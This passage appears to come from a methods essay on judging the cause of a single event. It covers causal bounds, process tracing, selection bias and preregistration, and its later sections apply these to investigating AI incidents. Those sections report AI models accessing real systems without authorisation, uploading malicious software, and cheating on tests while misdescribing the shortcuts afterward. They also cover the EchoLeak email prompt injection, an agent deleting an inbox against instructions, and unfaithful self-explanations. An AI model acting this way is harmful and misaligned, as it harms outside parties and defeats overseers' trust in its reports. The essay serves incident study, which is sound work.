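Statistics from a population can also help with a single case, even though they cannot identify which cases X caused. Return to the 10,000 industrial sites, where machines with feature X failed at 2 percent of sites and machines without it at 0.5 percent. Suppose there is no confounding, meaning that sites with and without X would have had the same failure rate if none had X. For a failure at a site with X, the probability that X caused it is at least

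1 − P(Y | not X) / P(Y | X) = 1 − .005/.02 = .75

The 2,000 sites with X had 40 failures. Without X, they would have had about 10. At most about 10 of the 40 would therefore have happened anyway, so X caused at least about 30.

The probability is exactly .75 if X never prevents a failure. If X prevents some failures while causing others, the probability could be higher. At the extreme, X could have caused all 40 failures and prevented 10 others that would have happened without it. This is also consistent with the data, so the upper bound is 1.

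The lower bound depends only on the ratio of the two risks, so when failures are rare, a case-control study can estimate it from the odds ratio. But confounding can make the bound wrong. If machines with X are also older and age causes the extra failures, the true probability that X caused the failure could be zero. The bound also applies to a failure about which the investigator knows only that X was present, so other evidence from the case can change it.

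Suppose X can cause a failure only by overheating a bearing, and bearings never overheat without X. Of the 2,000 machines with X, 1,000 overheat, and 35 of those fail. The other 1,000 stay cool, and 5 of them (0.5 percent) fail. Machines without X fail at the same 0.5 percent rate.

If the bearing in a failed machine stayed cool, X did not cause the failure. If it overheated, at most 5 of the 35 such failures would have happened without X, so the probability that X was the cause is at least 30/35, or .86. Before the bearing was checked, the lower bound was .75.

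Philip Dawid, Macartan Humphreys and Monica Musio proved in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* that this asymmetry is general. They consider chains in which X affects Y only through known intermediate steps, and they assume that the probabilities governing each step are known. Negative evidence about the steps can sometimes show that X was not the cause. Positive evidence can never make it certain that X was the cause, even if we observe infinitely many steps, as long as Y sometimes occurs without X. If every overheated machine in the bearing example failed, the lower bound would be .995, because about one in 200 would have failed anyway. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio also show that chains of at most two steps can produce the widest and narrowest bounds possible for any such chain, so dividing a mechanism into ever smaller steps is not valuable in itself.

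These results quantify Runhardt's objection. A complete record of the steps still leaves some doubt about causation, and the amount of doubt depends on how often each step would have happened without the one before it. Engineers can measure that frequency for machines that run by the thousand, but researchers studying a war or a revolution usually have to estimate it from general knowledge.

### Whether to put numbers on the evidence

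Instead of assigning likelihoods, a researcher can calculate how surprising the evidence would be if a rival theory were true. *A p-value for Process Tracing and other N=1 Studies* (2023) applies this idea, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, to a single case. The researcher supposes that a rival theory is true and calculates the *p-value*, which is how often a search would then turn up evidence at least as favourable to the preferred theory as the evidence found.

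The calculation treats the search for evidence as drawing balls without replacement from an urn, where some balls favour the theory and others favour its rival. For two favourable observations and none against, the p-value is at most .10. This is the chance of drawing both favourable balls in two draws from an urn that also holds three balls favouring the rival (2/5 × 1/4 = 1/10). With three favourable balls and four others, the chance of drawing all three favourable ones in three draws is 1/35, or about .03. The method is designed to be cautious, so it is more likely to miss a true theory than to accept a false one.

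The result depends on how the researcher searched. If a favourable ball is twice as easy to pick up as an unfavourable one, the chance of drawing both favourable balls from the first urn rises from .10 to 4/7 × 2/5, or about .23. *A p-value for Process Tracing* therefore includes a way to check how much a biased search would change the conclusion. It also lets researchers weight some observations more than others. Without weights, two strong traces with likelihood ratios of 7 each would count the same as two straws in the wind, although the first pair multiplies the odds by 49 and the second by 1.4.

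The probability that the rival is true depends on the prior and on how well the preferred theory explains the same evidence. The p-value calculation uses neither, so a p-value of .10 does not mean that the rival has a 10 percent chance of being true. The method suits a researcher who wants to show a sceptic that the evidence would be unusual under the sceptic's own theory, but it is less useful for ranking three rivals.

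In an appendix to *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), Fairfield and Charman reworked Fairfield's earlier research on taxing economic elites, replacing the process-tracing tests with explicit probabilities. They acknowledge that any number attached to an interview or a memo is partly arbitrary, and that a full calculation may be impractical for a complicated case. They still regard Bayesian reasoning as the right foundation, and think that working through the numbers trains a researcher's intuition. Brady and colleagues suggested that an informal approach, the political scientist Timothy McKeown's idea of "folk Bayesian" reasoning, may be more helpful than a technical one.

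The effect of this arbitrariness depends on which number is uncertain. In the smoking-gun example, changing the probability of the trace under the hypothesis from .70 to .80 moves the final probability only from .75 to .77. Changing its probability under the rivals from .10 to .05 moves the final probability to .86, and changing it to .20 moves it to .60. Researchers should therefore put most of their effort into estimating how often the same trace would appear under the rivals. Fairfield and Charman suggest a logarithmic scale for such judgements, like the one for loudness, because it is easier to say that a trace is faintly or strongly suggestive than to choose between .01 and .001.

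Publishing the numbers also helps readers see what they disagree about. Suppose a critic of the Dali investigation thinks the breaker would have opened first 40 percent of the time even if the wire was not the cause. Starting from the same prior of .30, the critic ends at .43 and the investigator at .75. They can then settle the difference by studying how often breakers open first on ships with bad fuel or faulty transformers.

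## Finding the selection effects that remain

Choosing a case only for its values of X and Y does not change how strongly a further trace supports or undermines the claim that X caused Y. This no longer holds if the traces themselves affect which cases become known. Even when it does hold, errors can arise if an investigator leaves out searches that found nothing, or if a reader applies a sound finding to cases where Y had a different cause.

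### Cases that become known because of their traces

Accidents with a clear physical cause make better reports than accidents without one, just as an AI failure that leaves a striking transcript is more likely to reach the news. Suppose a scorched terminal appears in 60 percent of blackouts caused by loose wires (H1) and 20 percent of those caused by bad fuel (H2). An agency reports on 90 percent of blackouts with scorching and 10 percent of those without it. The table covers 1,000 blackouts from each cause.

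| Cause | Scorched, reported | Scorched, unreported | Not scorched, reported | Not scorched, unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose wire (H1) | 540 | 60 | 40 | 360 |
| Bad fuel (H2) | 180 | 20 | 80 | 720 |

One singular claim is that a loose wire caused a particular blackout. The agency reported on this blackout and found scorching. Among reported blackouts with scorching, the table has 540 with a loose wire and 180 with bad fuel, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The ratio would be the same if the agency had reported on every blackout, because it did not report on a tenth of the scorched cases in each row.

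Now suppose that two engineers disagree about one model of switchboard. The first thinks loose wires cause all its blackouts, and the second thinks bad fuel does. Only one row of the table then applies, depending on who is right. If the first engineer is right, 540 of the 580 reported blackouts have scorching, or 93 percent. If the second is right, 180 of 260 have it, or 69 percent. Finding scorching in a reported case therefore favors the first engineer by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.35, because the agency's reports will probably describe scorching whichever engineer is right.

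The difference can be much larger. In *On statistical inference under selection bias*, Mandel and Rinott (2007) imagine scientists who consult a statistician only about experiments in which at most one patient reacted badly to a drug. In one such experiment, 1 of 20 patients did. The statistician starts by treating every level of risk as equally likely. If each experiment used a different dose with its own risk, the statistician can ignore the selection and conclude with 95 percent probability that the risk at this dose is between 1 and 24 percent. If all the experiments used the same dose, the scientists may have left out many with more bad reactions, and the range becomes 6 to 98 percent.

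This example helps with a long-running disagreement among statisticians about whether it matters that an analyst chose a quantity after seeing the data. Senn (2008) discusses a paradox that Philip Dawid described in 1994. A Bayesian reaches the same conclusion about the quantity whether the analyst chose it before or after seeing the data, while other statisticians insist that the selection matters. García Rasines, in *Selective Inference*, contrasts Dawid's position with more recent work by Daniel Yekutieli, who argues that some Bayesian analyses do need an adjustment. Mandel and Rinott's two versions suggest that the need for adjustment depends on whether the cases share one unknown truth or each have their own.

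### Two conditions for ignoring the selection

The ratio of 3 for a singular claim is correct only if the prior describes all blackouts, reported or not. In the table, half of all blackouts come from loose wires, and a ratio of 3 raises that to 75 percent. But loose wires account for 580 of the 840 reported blackouts, or 69 percent. An investigator who took the prior from published reports and then multiplied the odds by 3 would count the scorching twice and arrive at 87 percent.

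To prevent this mistake, Kotzen (2012) proposes in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* that we ask how probable each hypothesis makes the trace and the selection together, instead of taking the selection for granted. In an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, someone catches a large fish in a net that small fish can slip through. The catch is no evidence that the pond holds mostly large fish. But if an assistant who knew the pond had chosen that net because most of the fish were large, the choice of net would be evidence too.

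The agency was more likely to report the single blackout if a loose wire caused it (58 percent) than if bad fuel did (26 percent). The ratio is 2.23, and 2.23 × 1.35 is about 3. The engineers cannot use the 2.23, because a collection of published reports would exist whichever of them was right.

The engineers could recover some of this information by finding out how many blackouts the agency ignored. Betancourt (2024), in *Modeling Selection Processes*, shows that the number of rejected cases is informative even if we know nothing else about them. If the agency reported on five of ten known blackouts, that count alone favours the loose-wire theory by about 3.3 to 1, provided the engineers have the reporting rates right.

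The second condition is that the record must contain everything that influenced the reporting. Suppose the shipowner decides whether to release the evidence of scorching, and knows what really happened. An owner who bought bad fuel releases it 90 percent of the time, since it points to the wrong cause. An owner who neglected a loose wire releases it 30 percent of the time. The ratio for a released record of scorching is then

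(.6 × .3) / (.2 × .9) = 1

so the scorching is worthless as evidence, although it is perfectly genuine.

Researchers can check for this kind of selection by asking how they heard of the case, and whether they would have heard of it without its most persuasive trace. The best remedy is to draw the case from a register of all accidents of that type. If no register exists, they can try several plausible reporting rates and see how far the ratio falls.

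Selection effects can still bias a general claim after it is limited to the reported cases. *A Bayesian Method for Causal Modeling and Discovery Under Selection* (Cooper, 2000) describes a clinic for people with fatigue. Two unrelated causes of fatigue will probably be associated among its patients, even though neither causes the other in the patients or anyone else. To find out what causes what among the patients, a researcher still has to model how people come to visit the clinic.

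### Traces that the investigator leaves out

Selection can also happen after the case is chosen. Suppose an investigator looks for five independent traces, each with a probability of .6 under H1 and .2 under H2, and tells readers only that one turned up. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − .4⁵ = .990 under H1 and 1 − .8⁵ = .672 under H2. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.47, roughly half the ratio of 3 that readers would calculate if they thought the investigator had looked for only that trace.

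| What the reader knows | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H1, starting from .50 |
|---|---|---|
| The investigator looked for one trace and found it | 3 | .75 |
| The investigator looked for five and reports that one turned up | 1.47 | .60 |
| The investigator looked for five and found exactly one | 0.19 | .16 |

In the last row the investigator has disclosed everything, and the evidence counts against H1. The one trace found triples the odds of H1, but each of the four missing traces halves them. An investigator who looks for 20 such traces and reports one success gives readers almost no evidence about H1, because the likelihood ratio is about 1.01.

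These figures assume that the investigator would have reported whichever trace turned up. If the investigator had promised to report on the first trace regardless of the result, finding it would still be worth 3, and the other searches would matter only once their results were known. Effingham and Price (2017), in *Multiple studies and weak evidential defeat*, take a similar position on medical studies. Kotzen had argued that a correlation between an exposure and a disease remains just as credible after we learn of further studies of whether the exposure is linked to other, independent outcomes, even if we learn their results. Effingham and Price reply that the results can make a difference.

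An unbroken run of successes is a reason to ask for the full list of searches, because even if H1 is true, an investigator will find all five traces only 8 percent of the time. It is worth checking that the list is complete, because if it is, five successes favor H1 by a ratio of 243 to 1.

The omission need not be deliberate, since an investigator who never sampled the fuel cannot report that it was clean. Accident investigators call this problem "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find", a phrase of Erik Hollnagel's. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, warns in its *Loss Prevention Bulletin* that investigators usually rely on a ready-made model of accidents, such as falling dominoes or slices of Swiss cheese, and rarely acknowledge it. Most of these models assume that one event simply causes the next. An investigator using the domino model will look for the part that failed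 first, and may never ask why the crew had too little time to check the wiring.

Interviews can have the same problem, because people mostly answer the questions the interviewer asks. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo recommend including questions about the alternative explanations, so that the interviewer is equally tough on each.

### Lost records and hindsight

Some traces are missing because somebody decided not to leave them. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data* (Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte 2021) advises researchers to work out how the people in a case decided whether to leave evidence of their actions and motives. A missing trace is weaker evidence against a hypothesis if the search was poor, and it can be evidence for the hypothesis if someone had a motive to destroy the records.

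Suppose an incriminating memo would have existed with probability .6 under H1 and .2 under H2. Under H1, the guilty official destroys such a memo five times out of six, while under H2 nobody has a reason to destroy it. The probability that an investigator will find the memo is then .1 under H1 and .2 under H2. Finding it halves the odds of H1, and not finding it multiplies them by .9/.8, or about 1.1.

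Arguing that missing evidence was destroyed is dangerous because it lets a believer treat every gap in the record as proof of a cover-up. The investigator needs separate evidence of destruction, such as a missing number in a series of numbered memos or a log of deleted files. Without it, the investigator should show how the conclusion changes with different assumptions about what people destroyed.

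Hindsight distorts how people read the traces that survive. Once people know how events turned out, they tend to think the outcome was more predictable than it was. After a collision, an old email complaining about the wiring looks like a clear warning. But if half of all ships have similar emails in their files, and 60 percent of ships with wiring failures do, such emails are only 1.2 times as common on ships with wiring failures as on ships overall, so finding one is weak evidence of a wiring failure. Reading the files of a few ships that had no accident would help show how common these emails are.

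Reiman and Rollenhagen describe how a major accident can show that an accepted theory of safety was wrong, until somebody explains the accident afterwards in a way that fits the theory. They attribute this partly to hindsight bias.

The same bias can affect likelihoods. An investigator who already knows about the scorching may judge that a loose wire would produce it 90 percent of the time, when the true figure is 60. If the estimate for bad fuel stays at 20 percent, the ratio rises from 3 to 4.5. One check is to ask what the investigator would have concluded if the terminal had been clean. At 90 percent, a clean terminal should have cut the odds of a loose wire to one eighth of their previous value. An investigator who would have dismissed a clean terminal as unimportant does not believe the 90 percent estimate. Another check is to ask an engineer who has not heard about the scorching to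 estimate how often loose wires cause it.

### Testing an idea on the evidence that suggested it

In *The Bayesian foundations of iterative research in qualitative social science*, Fairfield and Charman (2018) reject George and Bennett's rule against testing a theory on the evidence that first suggested it. They argue that "prior" and "posterior" describe what evidence an analysis has included, not when the researcher learned it. Two people with the same information should reach the same conclusion, even if one thought of the hypothesis before reading the documents and the other afterwards.

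Their example comes from Marcus Kurtz's research on why Peru never developed an effective state. One theory is that mineral wealth kept the state weak by making taxes seem unnecessary. Another is that states grow strong when they face war, but Peru faced repeated military threats and stayed weak. A researcher then reads that during Chile's invasion in the 1880s, Peru's landowners collaborated with the occupiers and refused to support a general who was fighting back with armed peasants. The landowners depended on semi-servile peasants and feared them more than they feared the Chileans.

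This might suggest a third theory, that landowners resisted a strong state because they thought it would weaken their control over their workers. The landowners' behaviour would be very surprising under the first two theories but much less so under the third. Fairfield and Charman therefore count it as strong evidence for the third theory, even if it was also the source of the idea. They do not know whether Kurtz thought of the theory before or after finding this evidence, and say the order makes no difference.

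The philosopher Clark Glymour had objected to this view that if a researcher already knows something happened, its probability seems to be 1 under every hypothesis, so it cannot favour any of them. In an appendix, Fairfield and Charman reply that a likelihood describes how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, whether or not the researcher already knows about that evidence.

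A theory built to match the evidence needs a lower prior to account for the fit. Suppose you pick a card from a deck that a stranger has just shuffled, and it turns out to be the six of spades. If the stranger is a magician who forces people to draw that card, the draw was certain, while an ordinary shuffle gives it a probability of 1/52. But before the draw, you had no reason to expect a magician to force the six of spades rather than any other card. The magician theory must therefore divide its prior among 52 versions, one for each card, which exactly cancels its advantage. If you return the card, the stranger shuffles again, and you draw another six of spades, the magician theory gains a factor of 52 over the ordinary shuffle, because this time it predicted the card before the draw.

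The penalty is smaller when the researcher had less freedom to adjust the theory to the case. Suppose a government expands its social programmes when its approval rating is 44 percent, and a researcher proposes that it acts whenever approval falls below some threshold. If any threshold between 25 and 50 percent seemed plausible beforehand, only about a quarter of that range (44 and up) fits the facts, so the theory's odds fall to about a quarter of what they were.

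Fairfield and Charman are right that when a researcher thought of a hypothesis does not change the weight of the evidence. But their argument assumes that researchers judge priors and likelihoods fairly after seeing the evidence, and hindsight makes that hard. Mandel and Rinott also note that Bayesians avoid the selection problem only if they chose the model and the prior in advance.

### What preregistration adds

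*Preregistration* means publishing the hypotheses and the plan for testing them before collecting or analysing the evidence. Fairfield and Charman consider it unhelpful for qualitative research, partly because nobody can predict the evidence in enough detail. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a government cut taxes to stimulate demand, as Keynesian economists recommend, and registers the prediction that cabinet records will mention Keynesian ideas prominently. The records might show the finance minister using those ideas to justify the cut, or the rest of the cabinet laughing when somebody brings them up. Both would match the prediction, but only the first supports the hypothesis. Fairfield and Charman also argue that registration does not stop fraud, and cite a retracted study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green that had been preregistered.

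These objections show that researchers should not be bound to likelihoods they wrote down before seeing the evidence, but do not solve the problem of the five traces. Fairfield and Charman rely on readers to notice biased reasoning, but readers cannot correct for a search they do not know about. With a registered list of five traces, they could see that four are missing. The main benefit of registration for a single case is therefore the list, and a complete record of searches kept during the work would provide much the same benefit.

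According to Alan Jacobs's chapter *Pre-registration and Results-Free Review in Observational and Qualitative Research*, researchers have used preregistration almost entirely for experiments and other studies of future events. Historians who have already read an archive cannot register a plan that is blind to its contents, but they can still register one before opening a new archive or starting interviews.

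Journals can also make publication decisions before anyone knows the results. In a *Registered Report*, a format that Chambers and Tzavella (2021) date to a 2012 proposal, reviewers judge the question and methods first. This removes one reason for hiding failed searches, since a disappointing result no longer prevents publication. Findley and colleagues (2016) tried reviewing papers without their results at a political science journal and received few submissions from qualitative researchers.

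Fairfield and Charman recommend that authors openly discuss the evidence that counts most strongly against their conclusion. This takes little effort and works with or without registration.

### Carrying a finding to other cases

Even a correct explanation of one case can mislead people about others. This is the danger in "complexification based on extreme cases", the discovery of new causes in cases with extreme outcomes. Collier and Mahoney point out that a statistician with a truncated sample risks underestimating the main cause, while a case-study researcher risks overestimating the newly discovered ones.

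Collier and Mahoney find an example in *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy*, by Alexander George and Richard Smoke, which deals almost entirely with crises in which deterrence failed. George and Smoke wanted to explain why some attackers presented a fait accompli while others made a limited probe or applied controlled pressure. Collier and Mahoney think the book is extremely well designed for that question. In one passage, however, George and Smoke also used their cases to argue that deterrence theory was oversimplified. Even if the theory were right in general, other factors would have mattered most in the cases where deterrence failed, so finding them there is weak evidence against the theory.

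A researcher can reply that extreme cases have their own causes and that comparing them with ordinary cases would be misleading. Collier and Mahoney accept this defence, even if the narrower comparison introduces some bias. But a researcher who uses it cannot then apply the findings to ordinary cases. They would not accept it from Michael Porter, who claimed that the patterns found in ten competitive countries held much more widely.

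The same outcome can also have different causes in different cases. Suppose a researcher thinks loose wires are equally likely to cause any share of bridge strikes, from 0 to 100 percent. The researcher then picks one strike without regard to its cause and finds that a loose wire caused it. The researcher can now be 95 percent sure only that the share is between 16 and 99 percent. If the strike became known because of its loose wire, the researcher learns even less about the share.

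To apply a finding to a new case, a researcher needs evidence that the mechanism would work there too. It helps to list the conditions each step required and check whether the new case meets them. A sister ship with the same terminal blocks and label banding as the Dali could easily have the same fault. If its crew can restore power within seconds, the Dali's history is a good reason to expect a blackout on that ship, but not much evidence that it would collide with anything.

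The steps most likely to differ between cases deserve the closest checking. Two ships from the same yard probably have similar wiring, but their crews may have been trained differently. Almost any step could differ between two wars, so the researcher needs traces from the second war before applying the explanation to it. Collier and Mahoney recommend building some contrast with other cases into a study, even one that focuses mostly on a single extreme case.

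### Questions to ask about a finished study

Ricks and Liu (2018), in *Process-Tracing Research Designs*, provide a step-by-step checklist for planning a study. Readers of a finished one can ask the following questions:

1. Is the claim about this case, about a general theory, or about how often something happens?
2. How did the case become known, and would it have become known without its most important trace?
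3. Does the prior come from all cases of this kind, or only from those that somebody reported?
4. Did anyone with an interest in the result decide which records to release or destroy?
5. Which traces did the investigator look for, and which of them did not turn up?
6. Did the investigator search as hard for evidence of the rival mechanisms?
7. How common are the same traces in cases where nothing went wrong?
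8. Would the investigator have accepted the opposite finding as evidence against the explanation?
9. If the evidence suggested the explanation, how many other explanations could the author have fitted to it just as well?
10. Which piece of evidence counts most strongly against the conclusion, and does the author discuss it?
11. If the author applies the finding elsewhere, which conditions did the mechanism need, and has anyone checked that they hold there?

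## Testing the cause of an AI failure from one deployment

Most AI failures become public because they harmed someone or came close to doing so. The AI Incident Database, the most comprehensive public collection, depends on press reports and has more than 1,200 entries (Hoffmann, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, 2025). Anyone who picks a case from the database is selecting on the outcome, as the NTSB was when it investigated the Dali. But unlike the NTSB, an investigator of an AI failure can often return the system to its state before the failure and run it again with one thing changed.

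### How failures enter the record

Laws that require companies to report AI failures also mostly select on harm. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, such as a death, serious damage to property or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that this definition leaves out near misses. Companies have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for anything else. In June 2026 AI Investigations, an online resource for investigators of AI failures, said that Article 73 would apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, so some companies may not have to report until later.

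California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. It mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, but developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, adopts the same definition. US officials said in October 2026 that they were also requiring AI companies to notify the parties affected by security incidents (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*).

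Researchers can use such collections to list the ways AI causes harm. Hoffmann studied more than 200 incidents and found six mechanisms. People build some systems to do harm, misuse others, and attack others to make them misbehave. Harm also occurs unintentionally when a system makes errors, when its overseers fail to catch them, or when a system that works as designed does damage in a particular setting. Hoffmann then checked the list against 200 incidents drawn at random from the database.

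The list is evidence that each mechanism can occur, but not of how often it does. Hoffmann warns that the database overrepresents failures that attract attention, and it leaves out uses in which nothing went wrong.

Engineers' records filter failures differently. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) classifies 150 failures in systems that combine several AI components. It includes a failure only if it visibly affected users or alerted the engineer on call, and only if somebody had documented its root cause. In 51 percent of these failures, the system kept producing wrong output while passing all its health checks. Engineers took 4.2 days on average to notice such a failure, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. The true share is probably higher, since the sample cannot include failures that nobody has noticed. The sample also leaves out failures that engineers could not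 explain, so it makes AI failures look easier to diagnose than they are.

Reviewers can disagree even about the outcome. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers rated the severity of harm in ten incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. An investigator should therefore define Y as a concrete event, such as the deletion of a database, rather than as a "severe" incident.

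Some people who collect AI incidents explain where their cases came from. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the evaluation group METR, says that 18 of the incidents came from METR's own capability tests, and that not every cheating attempt found in those tests is included. Readers then know not to treat the number of incidents as a rate.

A developer can calculate a rate, because it also has transcripts of the runs in which nothing went wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The incidents involved six runs out of roughly 141,000 in which Anthropic thought Claude might have had internet access, or about four in 100,000. In August, Anthropic found that its search had missed some transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. The rate is also weak evidence about ordinary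 use, because the tests instructed Claude to break into a target.

### The records an investigator needs

A news report rarely contains enough detail to test why a system failed. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, look for causes in three places: how the developer built the system, the circumstances in which it was working, and errors in how it handled the task. They list the records that would help to test each possibility, which fall into these groups:

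| Records | Examples | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, web pages and tool results the model received; its written reasoning; its actions, with times | What information the model had before it acted |
| System documentation and access | Exact model version, log of recent changes, settings, access to the model itself | Whether a recent change preceded the failure, and whether a rerun reproduces it |
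| Tool information | Permissions, error messages, state of each tool before and after | Whether a tool failed, or let the model do more than the task required |

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show what happens without these records. An attacker could make Copilot reveal private information by hiding instructions in an email. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The public advisories fit both explanations, but Copilot's written reasoning might have shown which was correct.

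The records may not survive for long. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered to store nothing for some customers. AI Investigations warns that shutting down the agent can also destroy evidence. Its guide for the first hours after an incident recommends revoking the agent's passwords and access keys first, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and shutting it down only as a last resort.

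Two further checks are specific to AI agents. The first is whether the agent could write to its own log, because the log would then be partly its own account. The second is whether an instruction was lost in compaction, the step in which a long-running agent replaces older material with a summary. In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted much of a user's inbox after she had told it not to act. The most common explanation is that compaction had removed her instruction, but AI Investigations notes that this was the user's own reconstruction and that nobody else has examined it.

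### Running the system again

An investigator can rerun a failure by giving the model the transcript up to a point shortly before the harmful action and letting it continue. The same model can respond differently to the same input, so the investigator does this many times and counts how often the action recurs. The investigator then changes one item in the transcript, the suspected cause, and repeats the runs. If the action occurs at rate p₁ with the suspected cause and p₀ without it, then p₁ − p₀ estimates the average effect of the cause from that starting point.

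As with the industrial machines, the probability that the suspected cause made the difference in the original failure is at least 1 − p₀/p₁. Confounding is much less of a problem here, because the investigator decides which runs contain the cause. But the two rates have to be the ones that applied in the original setting.

Anthropic published a set of such reruns in September 2026. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company in a security exercise, but it came across a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that instead. One explanation is that the model thought the real company was part of a simulation. A competing explanation is that it recognised the company as real but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. Anthropic reran the transcript with different pieces of evidence added.

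| Evidence added to the transcript | Reruns in which the model accessed the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a real business, several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

If the model had attacked because it thought the company was fictional, proof that the company was real should have deterred it. That proof made almost no difference, while evidence about permission made a large one, so the results favour the second explanation. The lower bound for the company's notice is 1 − .23/.69, or about two thirds, which means the notice would have prevented at least that share of the accesses in the unmodified reruns. Most of the access that still occurred with the notice was limited to reading pages or data.

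The rate of zero with the operator's note is also an estimate. The published percentages are consistent with 48 reruns per condition. If there were 48, the true rate with the note could still be as high as about 6 percent.

These reruns added something that might prevent the action, rather than removing something that might have produced it. The operator's note shows that a clear prohibition would have stopped Opus 4.7, but it doesn't show why the model was inclined to carry on without one.

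Rerunning an event can also show that it was a fluke. In another incident, an unreleased research model broke into an outside system, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. Anthropic replayed that moment, letting the model take up to ten further actions each time, and it stopped in only 5.5 percent of reruns. When Anthropic replaced the name with a fictitious one, the model never stopped. Recognising a real company therefore had a small average effect, but it was probably necessary for the original stop.

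The model's behavior over a longer period is harder to estimate. If the model had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 200 actions about two thirds of the time. If the same inclination to continue affected every decision, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

An investigator's change may have side effects, so reruns need controls. Anthropic also inserted a sentence into the research model's reasoning. A statement that the environment was real made the model stop every time, and a statement that it was simulated made it continue every time. A neutral sentence raised the stopping rate from 5.5 to 14 percent. Without this control, a reader might have attributed the whole increase from 5.5 to 100 percent to the claim that the environment was real.

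The point where a rerun starts also matters. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model stopped in 90 percent of reruns when Anthropic reminded it of the limits of its task immediately before an action, but in only 40 percent when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action. A rerun that begins late in a transcript includes everything the model has already done, so it can't show what would have happened if the model had acted differently earlier.

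Finally, a rerun may differ from the original in exactly the respect under investigation. Claude reached the real internet in these incidents, but Anthropic used simulated responses in its longer reruns to avoid repeating the harm. A model that calls such an environment a simulation is right, so Anthropic is cautious about using simulated versions of the incident to draw conclusions about how models behave when their actions have real effects.

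### A model's explanation of its own behaviour

A model's own account of why it did something is weak evidence of the cause. In its first report, in July, Anthropic concluded from Claude's repeated statements in its reasoning that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

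The evidence against the July conclusion came from several experiments on Mythos 5. Anthropic gave separate copies of the model the results that the original had received from the internet, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of these results to be signs of a real system, whereas during the incident the model had described such evidence as real in about 1 percent of its steps.

Anthropic then reran the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. If belief in a simulation had been driving the behaviour, the model should have gone ahead less often. The belief still mattered, because when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet,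 the model never uploaded the software by its original route, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

The answers also varied with the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm 13 percent of the time when asked an ordinary follow-up question, but 27 percent of the time when Anthropic described its answer as a private note. Opus 4.7 said in 75 percent of cases that it had permission to access the company's system, but when Anthropic asked who had given that permission, it conceded every time that it had none. An investigator who asked only one of these questions could have reported either answer as the model's view, depending on which question they chose.

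The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) checked whether leading models cheated on its cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models took forbidden shortcuts, and when the institute asked them about it afterwards, they described the shortcuts as wrong less than half the time.

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is usually better evidence than an explanation it gives later, because an investigator's question cannot have influenced it. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI models that wrote about gaming a test before gaming it. Anthropic still relies most on written reasoning and follow-up answers, because researchers have more experience interpreting them than interpreting reruns. But Ezell and colleagues and Anthropic all warn that a model does not always write down the reasoning that leads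 to its actions.

This especially weakens conclusions drawn from finding nothing suspicious. Suppose a model that deliberately takes a forbidden shortcut writes down its plan nine times in ten, and a model that takes one by mistake never writes such a plan. A transcript without a plan then cuts the odds that the shortcut was deliberate to a tenth of their earlier value. If the deliberate model writes down its plan only half the time, the same transcript only halves the odds. Investigators should therefore read the reasoning for possible explanations, then test them by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

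### Two failures that developers traced by changing the system

On 8 July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Bad training or a recent change to Grok's instructions could have caused these posts. Four days later, xAI blamed an update to the code that supplied the instructions. The update had been active for 16 hours. To find the lines responsible, xAI had run "multiple ablations and experiments" (an ablation is a rerun with one component removed). It identified three lines, which told Grok (1) not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, (2) to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and (3) to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

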